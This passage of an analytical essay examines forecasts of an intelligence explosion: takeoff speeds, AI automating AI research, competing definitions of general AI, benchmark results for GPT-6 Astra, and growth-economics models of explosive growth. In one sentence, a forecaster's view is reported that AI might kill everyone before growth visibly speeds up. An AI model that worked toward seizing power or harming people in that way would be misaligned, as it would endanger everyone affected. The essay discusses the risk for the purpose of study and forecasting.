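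The time it takes to train a new model matters a great deal for the fastest forecasts. In Chan and colleagues' central estimate, software efficiency is doubling every two weeks by the time progress is ten times faster, so a three-month training run would span six or seven doublings. The estimate can only be right if most improvements reach the AI researchers without a full new run. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes like training would hold back progress.

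### From the speed-up to the plateau

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely to stop growth from accelerating. If each round also raises A by the same percentage, an intelligence explosion passes through four phases:

1. **Human-paced growth.** People do the research, and progress is exponential.
2. **The speed-up.** AI does more and more of the work, so the rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential.
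3. **Machine-paced growth.** The rounds can't get any shorter, and progress is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. **The plateau.** AI systems approach some ceiling, and the curve bends into an S.

In the example with the floor, growth rises from 1.4-fold to 16-fold a year during the speed-up and then stays at that rate until a ceiling slows it. The third phase depends on the assumption that each round adds the same percentage. If each round added the same fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. If the percentage gain kept rising, as it does in the A² example, growth would keep accelerating even if rounds stayed the same length.

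The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic would fit the second phase, but it gives little idea of how fast the third would be. Ord describes a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which has no singularity, though an economist using the standard equation might infer one. Cunningham and colleagues similarly point out that an acceleration can sustain itself for a time and then stop, because the strength of each feedback can change as AI improves. Data on whether the rounds are getting shorter would help, and Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

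The plateau could come at very different heights. Jones's equation has no ceiling at all, since it makes ideas steadily harder to find but never lets them run out. Ord regards this as an accident of a simple formula, and lists several limits that it omits:

- **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game that was stacked against it, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems.
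- **Physical resources.** The solar system has one star, and expansion to others would be slow.
- **Hardware and algorithms.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use its chips far less well than some other design would.
- **Training data.** Much useful knowledge has never been put into words, so a system could be brilliant in some fields and poor in others.
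- **The starting system.** The first AI to improve itself may have flaws that stop the process early, or its successors may become too complex to improve.

Only the last few of these limits are likely to matter for the premise that general AI will lead to superintelligence. A system that had used up a star's energy would be far past the threshold for superintelligence, but one that stalled because its design had become unmanageable might never reach it. Nobody knows which limit comes first. An explosion need not end close to perfect intelligence, and different explosions could end at different levels.

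### Infinite scores

Some measures can go to infinity without any system becoming infinitely capable. Engineers often measure reliability by how long a machine runs between failures. A similar measure for an AI system is the number of questions it answers for each mistake. If that number rises from ten to a thousand to a million, the system's accuracy rises from about 90% to 99.9% to 99.9999%. If the system stops making mistakes altogether, the number of questions per mistake becomes infinite, while accuracy reaches 100%.

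Ord argues that METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind. A system with an infinite horizon could do the sorts of computer work in METR's tests with perfect reliability, however long the task. But it might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, and a rival system might solve much harder problems with much less compute. Extending the time-horizon curve to infinity therefore wouldn't show when superintelligence would arrive.

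Ord compares the mistake to one in physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole, in 1916, contained an infinity at the hole's outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the choice of coordinates, not anything physical at the boundary.

Taking the logarithm of A can turn accelerating growth into steady growth, but if A goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. One measure can go to infinity while another doesn't if the second has a maximum or covers abilities that the first leaves out. This may be true of computational efficiency. Unlimited efficiency would give a company unlimited AI labour of the kind it already had, which might still do badly at work whose quality no program can check. Ord therefore says that models in which A is efficiency describe an "efficiency explosion". He thinks they may understate what could happen,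 because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Gradual or abrupt

In debates about superintelligence, continuity can mean that the old trend survives a change in what drives it. It can also mean that AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence gradually rather than in a sudden jump. Forecasters call this transition, whether gradual or sudden, the takeoff. According to AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days.

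Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how fast this could happen on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find a few crucial insights and that its AI could then improve itself to superintelligence in weeks or hours. Hanson replied that progress usually consists of many small innovations, which competing firms copy from or sell to one another, so no single project would contribute enough to leave everyone else behind. His own growth modes led him to consider a world economy that doubles every few weeks, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together.

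Hanson's view looks better so far. Large companies have built the leading AI systems with huge computing budgets and many incremental improvements, and their rivals have usually caught up within months. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens once AI can do the research by itself, which nobody has yet observed. If one company's unreleased models kept improving much faster than everyone else's, his prediction that a single project would get far ahead would become more plausible, even without any sudden insight.

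In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff. Even that would be fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, about twice the rate China averaged during its long boom. In Bostrom's terms, it could easily be a moderate takeoff.

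Christiano and Yudkowsky met in an online chat in September 2021 to work out why they disagreed. *MIRI Conversations* summarises Christiano's view as a steady increase in investment and capability, with the economy already growing extremely fast by the time general AI arrives. Yudkowsky expected a sharp transition instead. He also objected to the test, because he thought output might grow at an ordinary rate until AI killed everyone, in which case the one-year doubling it relies on would never happen.

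Gradual progress in AI can also look abrupt when measured by economic output. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains that AI might improve steadily for years while it accounts for a tiny part of the economy, and then overtake the rest very quickly. A reply in its discussion gives an example in which AI output triples every year and AI can replace people perfectly. If human output stays at 100, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output also reaches 100, because the total then rises from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years the total rose from about 101 to 200. Even slight growth in human output would have made that a doubling too, so the takeoff just counts as slow.

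If AI output quadruples every year instead, the takeoff counts as fast. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 50, and takes the total from 150 to 300. In the four years before that, the total rose by only half. AI output grows at a steady percentage rate in both this case and the slow one. Christiano's test is useful because anyone can check it against published figures, but it measures how fast AI spreads through the economy as much as how fast AI improves.

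### Estimates of the speed

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson defined takeoff by what AI could do, whether or not anyone had put it to work. Takeoff begins when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily perform all of them. He first estimated how much more effective compute would be needed to get from the start to the end. Effective compute is the amount of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both quadruples it. He then modelled how quickly effective compute would grow as companies spent more and AI took over part of the research.

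Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's result as about three years from 20% to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. It compares such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, which is terrifying even though the slope is continuous. The model can't settle the dispute with Yudkowsky, though, because it largely assumes away a sudden jump from a single insight. Davidson explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that most of the analysis assumes capabilities rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms.

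Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected a faster final stage in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines AI systems doing the work of 100 million human researchers on one company's chips. He thinks they could make a decade of algorithmic progress, a gain of about 100,000-fold, in a year or less, and perhaps get from general AI to superintelligence in under a year. If the last tenth of a researcher's job proves hard to automate, he expects a delay of only a couple of years.

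Aschenbrenner's forecast of a 100,000-fold gain in a year means a doubling every 22 days. If each new model took three months, there would be only four in that year, and each would have to bring a nearly 18-fold improvement. If each brought only one doubling, the same gain would take a little over four years. The forecast depends on very large gains from each new model, or on many improvements that don't require a new model.

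Aschenbrenner considers the shortage of compute for experiments the most important bottleneck, and reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading companies, which casts doubt on how much extra research effort helps. A lack of chips may explain this, but automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would have the same problem. Aschenbrenner replies that automated researchers would waste less compute. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. That would support a large speed-up, but the savings are hard to repeat once nearly every experiment is well chosen.

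Davidson and Houlden estimated probabilities for the final stage in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), assuming that AI had fully automated AI research. They varied the initial speed-up, the returns to research effort, and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated a chance of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten years into the same period.

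Estimates of the distance to the limits are mostly guesswork. The authors asked various people how far AI might surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then had others review the answers. In the discussion of the paper, one author agreed that the range should have been much wider, which would give more weight to very dramatic explosions. Widening the range at both ends would also give more weight to explosions that stop early.

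These estimates start from the point when AI can do all the research, or a good part of all cognitive work. METR (2025) instead asked forecasters about acceleration by a fixed date, whether or not AI had reached that point. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it surveyed eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events of all kinds. It asked how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

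Such a small group is weak evidence of expert opinion, and METR warns that participants differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. When the forecasters assumed that AI did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, reaching 20.5%. Assuming good results on research tasks of about a day changed few participants' forecasts, because many already expected such results by 2027. The two AI-run projects that the original authors rejected in July 2026 suggest that AI had not yet met the month-long condition.

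METR's later findings at Anthropic make a threefold acceleration look more likely than those medians imply. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, and its earlier pace was already almost twice that of the public frontier before April 2024. If Anthropic's index is comparable with Epoch AI's, its recent pace is between three and four times that of the public frontier before April 2024. The size of the acceleration therefore depends heavily on the baseline. These findings don't settle the forecast, which concerns effective compute and requires the faster pace to last for two years.

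The forecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within one year. For each event, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration in AI progress, but the gap remained. This was because many superforecasters expected physical barriers, technical barriers and human intervention to keep faster AI progress from changing the rest of the world so quickly.

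## Whether general AI must come before superintelligence

Forecasters who estimate the time from general AI to superintelligence assume that general AI comes first. In one sense it has to, because a superintelligence is general by definition. But AI might never pass through a recognisable stage at which it is about as capable as a person. Even if it does, another kind of AI may already have started the feedback loop.

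Superhuman skill in a single field can clearly come before general AI. *AI as IA* (2025) cites the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, as an example of what Bostrom calls domain-specific superintelligence. The harder case is a system with many skills at very different levels.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how AI changes firms and wages, defines general AI and superintelligence relative to a human range of skills. Each person has a profile of skill levels, one for each field, and the human range consists of all these profiles and their weighted averages. An AI system is "minimal AGI" if its profile lies within this range, and superintelligent if its skill level is higher than any person's in every field.

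Suppose there are only two fields, mathematics and learning on the job, and three people, who score 90 and 40, 40 and 90, and 50 and 50. An AI system that improves evenly, from 30 in both fields to 60 and then 95, passes through the human range on its way to superintelligence. Another system goes from 60 and 10 to 150 and 30, and then to 200 and 95. It becomes superintelligent without ever entering the human range. For most of its development, it is far better than anyone at mathematics and worse than everyone at learning on the job.

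*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level intelligence" doesn't define anything, because people differ so much in ability, education and tools, and because human skills suit a narrow range of tasks. That is a good reason not to look for an exact threshold, but the five premises require only a rough one, the ability to replace people in nearly all cognitive work. Employers would notice if they had a system that could do this.

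### AI that only does AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, doesn't start with general AI. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has four milestones:

1. A superhuman coder does the programming in AI research as well as the best human engineers, but faster and more cheaply.
2. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all the cognitive work in AI research.
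3. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better at AI research than the best human.
4. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

AI research drives the whole sequence, and AI gains general ability at some point during it. The group's December 2025 model adds a stage in which AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but this stage comes after the superhuman AI researcher.

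Cunningham and colleagues explain how the loop could run without general AI. They separate narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. The condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate is:

(effect of efficiency on further progress) + (effect of narrow capability on progress × effect of efficiency on narrow capability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The condition doesn't include broad capability. For broad capability to accelerate too, gains in efficiency must keep carrying over to it, which adds a third term to the sum.

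Suppose the two terms above add up to 1.2. The growth rate of efficiency then rises by about 0.2% for each 1% rise in efficiency. Suppose also that the carry-over to broad capability weakens by 0.3% for each 1% rise in efficiency, perhaps because most practical work requires data that nobody has collected. The sum for broad capability is then 0.9. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, its growth rate has quadrupled, but the growth rate of broad capability has halved.

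Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because programs can check narrow work automatically. AI systems might remain worse at learning efficiently in new environments, or at the judgement that researchers call taste. But the model's clean division between narrow and broad progress is a simplification. A system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples and keep learning after their release, and narrow progress would then quickly become broad.

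AI research may also be less narrow than the model implies. Someone has to decide which experiments should get scarce compute, often from noisy results. Making an AI system better at medicine requires a person or system that can tell good medical work from bad. A system that could do all of this would already be fairly close to general AI. The rejection of both AI-run research projects in July 2026 fits this view. AI could probably do most AI research before it is general, but it is less clear that it could do all of it.

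If the feedback loop in AI research starts while AI is still poor at most other work, general AI and superintelligence might arrive within months of each other. General AI would then have little time to drive further acceleration, so the argument's two stages of acceleration would merge and the next-driver premise would be false or barely true. The feedback premise would need only a small change, replacing "general AI" with "AI that can do AI research".

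### Superhuman and unreliable at once

Recent AI systems look more like the uneven example than the even one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. But Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. People can solve all of the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test.

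Part of this failure came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. When OpenAI let Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, Sol's score tripled. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. The 99.9% figure was widely shared alongside Sol's 7.8%, but TNW points out that the fair comparison is with 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score. With the memory features, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting, far above its score at the highest setting without them. Its main difficulty without them was apparently keeping track of what it had already worked out.

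With those features, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure, because even an AI system that solved the games might need to explore much more than people do. Learning speed is arguably a better measure of generality than any list of skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes using it for that reason, and argues that the most capable AI systems need not have the same mix of abilities as people. But Astra's result comes from games with fixed rules and definite goals, which most jobs lack.

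Astra did much worse on tests closer to office work. It scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on workflows with many steps, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra did worse than Sol in some areas, including customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. Meanwhile, Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check.

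A single score can hide this unevenness. *A Definition of AGI* divides human cognition into ten areas worth 10% each, and gave GPT-5 57% in 2025. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, because a person with an extreme weakness in one usually has serious problems as a result.

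One way to reflect this is to multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root. GPT-5's total then falls from 57% to zero because its memory score is 0%. If that score rose to 10%, the ordinary average would rise by one point, to 58%, while the new measure would jump to 49%. A small improvement in the weakest area could therefore look like the sudden arrival of general AI or like a minor change, depending on how the tester combines the scores.

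AI abilities are uneven, so the first general system will already be superhuman in its best fields, and the human-level stage may be short or even invisible. But a superintelligence has to beat the best people even in its worst fields. If skills that depend on slow, real-world feedback improve slowly, a system could spend many years above human level in most fields without being superintelligent. In the meantime, it might transform mathematics and software without ever being what most people mean by either general AI or superintelligence.

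### Many specialised systems

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that general ability doesn't have to belong to a single system. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating text or designing a circuit. Some of these services would build new ones whenever people needed something that no existing service could do, so the collection as a whole would be general.

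AI could still improve AI in this picture, because better development services would produce better tools for developing services. But nobody could point to the first general AI, because an industry that automates one task after another has no obvious moment at which it reaches human level.

The ARC-AGI-3 results offer Drexler some support. Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when only the software around the model changed, so the ability belonged to the model and software together. Falling costs would also make large collections of AI systems practical. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. If that continued, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. However, running more copies doesn't supply skills that every copy lacks, such as the ability to learn on the job.

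AI companies have mostly built general models instead of separate, limited services. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes one model that formats contracts, lays out circuit boards, builds 3D games and drafts tax returns. A single model can apply what it learned in one field to another, and it avoids the loss of information when one service hands work to the next. Drexler could answer that a company can still build limited services out of a general model. Neither approach undermines the feedback premise, which depends on whether AI can do the research, however developers divide the work.

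### Whether GPT-6 Astra is general AI

When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached general AI, and that people might later decide it had arrived with this model. Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials didn't formally make the claim. A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and announced that general AI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he gave no definition or further evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra still fell short of the usual definitions.

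ARC Prize, on whose test Astra got its most impressive result, also declined to call Astra general AI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of general AI.

The answer depends mostly on the definition:

| Definition of general AI | How the evidence bears on it |
|---|---|
| About as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Astra has a reasonable claim |
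| Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Scores of 41% and 59% on office tests make this doubtful |
| Able to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Astra achieved this on one set of games, which says little about other skills |
| As versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult (*A Definition of AGI*) | GPT-5 fell well short in 2025, mainly because of memory |

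The last definition is particularly strict because it requires parity across the full range of abilities, so even exceptional ability in mathematics cannot make up for a poor memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the systems in the 2025 study fail it for this reason.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI*, but in this dispute he used ten requirements from a bet he had made, and Forrester considers several of them closer to superintelligence. That complaint about the requirements is fair, but it doesn't help Huang, who gave no criteria. Fortune (2026) reports that some computer scientists avoid the term AGI because nobody can measure it, while others think companies like the term because it is vague.

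Astra probably doesn't qualify as general AI under the definition used for the five premises, because it is too unreliable at long tasks. If it does qualify, then general AI has already arrived and its arrival alone was not enough to bring superintelligence within weeks, so the feedback premise must depend on some further ability.

### What the forecast dates refer to

Forecasts for general AI differ by more than 20 years, but they refer to very different achievements:

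| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Machine passes a demanding Turing test, in which judges can't tell it from a person | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 |
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | December 2027 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
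| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | General AI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | General AI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Kurzweil and the AI Futures Project disagree about how fast the process goes and what drives it. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* puts human-level AI first and leaves 16 years between the two stages. In *AI 2027*, the process starts with programming and takes nine months. Those dates come from a single scenario, and the AI Futures Project's median estimates were later even when it published the scenario. It has revised those estimates since.

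Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters, offers a rough test of how much definitions matter. By July 2026, about 1,800 people had answered its question on weakly general AI and about 1,900 its question on the first general AI system. The weak version requires passing a text-based Turing test, scoring well on a school mathematics exam, passing a test of language understanding and succeeding at an old video game. The strong version requires a longer and harder Turing test, expert knowledge, programming and the ability to assemble a complicated model car. The median dates are four years apart, even though many of the same people probably answered both questions. Some of that gap comes from the robotics requirement, which isn't part of the feedback premise.

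AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers found an even larger gap. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the answers should have been close together. The survey is old and its dates no longer deserve much weight, but the 69-year gap shows how much the answers depended on the question's wording.

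The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, used the most demanding definition of general AI in the table, which required a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Such a system would be far above the median person in all of these occupations, and arguably closer to superintelligence than to the general AI that Brockman had in mind. The panel gave a median estimate of 80% for the chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that general AI existed. The dates of 2047 and 2050 assume that this happens, so the unconditional dates would be later.

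Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 15 to 18 years between the institute's dates and the later Metaculus date probably reflect both a harder target and different views of the pace of progress. Nobody can separate the two effects without asking the same people about both targets.

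The feedback loop could also start early even if general AI arrives late. Someone could expect AI to take over AI research by 2030 but not to outperform leading professionals in every occupation until 2050. Forecasts about AI research are more relevant to the feedback premise than forecasts about general AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help will exist by the end of 2028.

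## Whether superintelligence would speed up technology in general

A system that can redesign itself inside a data centre still needs a laboratory to test a drug and a building site to put up a power station. On the technology premise, superintelligence would speed up technology as a whole anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, defend this view by describing three explosions, each leading to the next:

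1. In the intelligence explosion, AI research effort comes to dwarf human research effort.
2. In the technology explosion, this effort brings a large and lasting rise in the pace of technological progress.
3. In the industrial explosion, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, and physical production grows rapidly.

In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect the technology explosion to bring "a century in a decade". They illustrate this by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years starting in 1925. People would walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

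The forecast relies on two trends. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continue, the number of AI workers of a given ability can grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as 600 times faster, because 2,400% is 600 times 4%. Doubling times give a fairer comparison. AI effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, a ratio of about 80.

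They then consider the decade after AI research effort matches that of people:

| Growth per year | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | none | 2-fold |
| Training efficiency | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Compute for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over the decade | about 10 million-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

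They use an equation like Jones's to calculate that research effort must grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of progress. They round this up to 1,000-fold, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which raises the requirement to 10,000-fold. Even in the conservative case, effort grows 1,000 times more than that, so they consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

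The weakest part of this argument is the final factor of ten, which depends on enough extra thinking making up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, ten million times as much thinking may achieve little more than a thousand times as much would.

### Machines that replace workers

Growth economists reach a similar forecast from the role of labour in production. If a company doubles its machines but not its staff, its output less than doubles, because it has too few people to run them. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output. The economy would then grow as follows:

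growth rate of output = investment rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which people invest 20% of output, capital is worth two and a half years of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. With those values, growth after machines replace workers is 20% × 0.4 − 5%, or 3% a year, so replacing workers needn't make growth explosive by itself. But if new ideas double what each machine produces, growth rises to 11%, and if they double it again, growth rises to 27%.

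When machines also do the research, the economy can buy those ideas too, which restores the old loop between output and invention.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed the loop in 2017. Jones and Tonetti summarise their work as finding that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) emphasises the other conclusion of the 2017 analysis, that sectors which are hard to improve can hold growth back. Davidson's 2021 report "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?" defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu found that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They also thought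 that regulation could prevent it by restricting how companies develop and use AI.

The models give similar results for what would follow from replacing labour, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because whether AI can replace nearly all labour is a separate question. The answer to that question matters more than the choice of model.

### Weak links

The long fall in the price of computing did not make the leading economies grow faster. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, explains that cheaper computing does not necessarily affect overall growth, because production also takes labour, energy and materials, which he calls "stuff". Progress in computing can make growth accelerate without limit if information can readily replace stuff in production, but otherwise further progress eventually stops mattering to the economy.

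Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the inputs that hold everything else back "weak links". Economists often illustrate the idea with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. A set of slides by Jones also shows that information technology has remained between 3% and 4.5% of the American economy since 1985, because its prices have fallen so fast. When a sector becomes very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it than its growing output would suggest, and further improvements add less to the economy's total output.

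Jones and Tonetti calculate how much richer a country would become if one part of its economy became unlimited and nothing else changed:

output afterwards / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is that part's share of GDP, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between different kinds of work. Their formula gives these multiples of current output:

| What becomes unlimited | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
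|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% of the economy | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. With that value, unlimited software makes the country about 1% richer, and unlimited cognitive work makes it about 19% richer.

Those gains leave out what the replaced workers do next. Suppose that they, and everything else once devoted to cognitive work, move to the remaining work and are as productive there as the people and machines already doing it. The remaining work then gets 1.5 times its old resources, and total output rises by about 79% instead of 19%. Many workers would be less productive than that, such as accountants who became electricians, so the true figure would probably fall between the two. The gain would still be a one-time increase, spread over however long the change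 took.

The bottom row shows why economists can accept this formula and still disagree about explosive growth. Automating 95% of the economy leaves output finite, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%. Jones and Tonetti suggest those tasks might include comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten class. If machines could do them too, the limit would disappear. The dispute is therefore mostly about the last few tasks, and evidence from partly automated economies is least helpful for those.

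Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This happens even though each doubling of the stock of ideas makes further growth in ideas eight times harder.

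The fast simulation starts with 4.2% annual growth in 2020, about twice the actual rate, so the economy is not yet on that path. The slow simulation depends on an unreliable measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and when machines took them over. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

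Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, takes the view in its title. That view fits the slow simulation but not the fast one, in which growth more than doubles within 20 years. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He concludes in his slides that growth could explode, "but slowly".

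### Laboratories, factories and patients

Research also has weak links. Jones and Tonetti's formula can be applied to research instead of GDP. For unlimited thinking to make research ten times as productive with a fixed supply of experiments, thinking would have to account for 54% of research costs if σ is 0.75, 90% if σ is 0.5, and 99.5% if σ is 0.3. MacAskill and Moorhouse's extra factor of ten doesn't change these shares, because thinking is already unlimited in the formula.

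Their own example, the atomic bomb, shows how much of the work of developing a technology can be something other than thinking. Most of the Manhattan Project's money paid for plants that produced uranium and plutonium, not for the laboratory that designed the bomb. Better scientists might have chosen cheaper methods, but someone would still have had to build the plants. More recently, Moderna's scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Trials and manufacturing took until December, even though governments did a great deal to speed them up.

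Slow experiments don't always make progress slow, however. Suppose companies take four years to find a drug and six to test it. Instant discovery would cut the total from ten years to six. But if companies could also run a hundred times as many trials in parallel, new drugs would arrive a hundred times as often after the first six years. Patients, hospitals and money would limit the number of trials. Long experiments slow progress more when each depends on the result of the last, since only one six-year trial can be completed in a decade.

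MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such work would slow the technology explosion, but give several reasons to think the explosion would still happen. AI systems could learn more from existing data. They could replace some experiments with simulations in fields such as biochemistry and materials science. They could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the most useful experiments.

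Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is good evidence for the value of simulation. Scientists have used it to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which MacAskill and Moorhouse say would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that experimenters had spent decades working out. In fields without such data, someone has to make the measurements first. A predicted structure also doesn't show whether a drug is safe, so it shortens the search for new drugs more than it shortens clinical trials.

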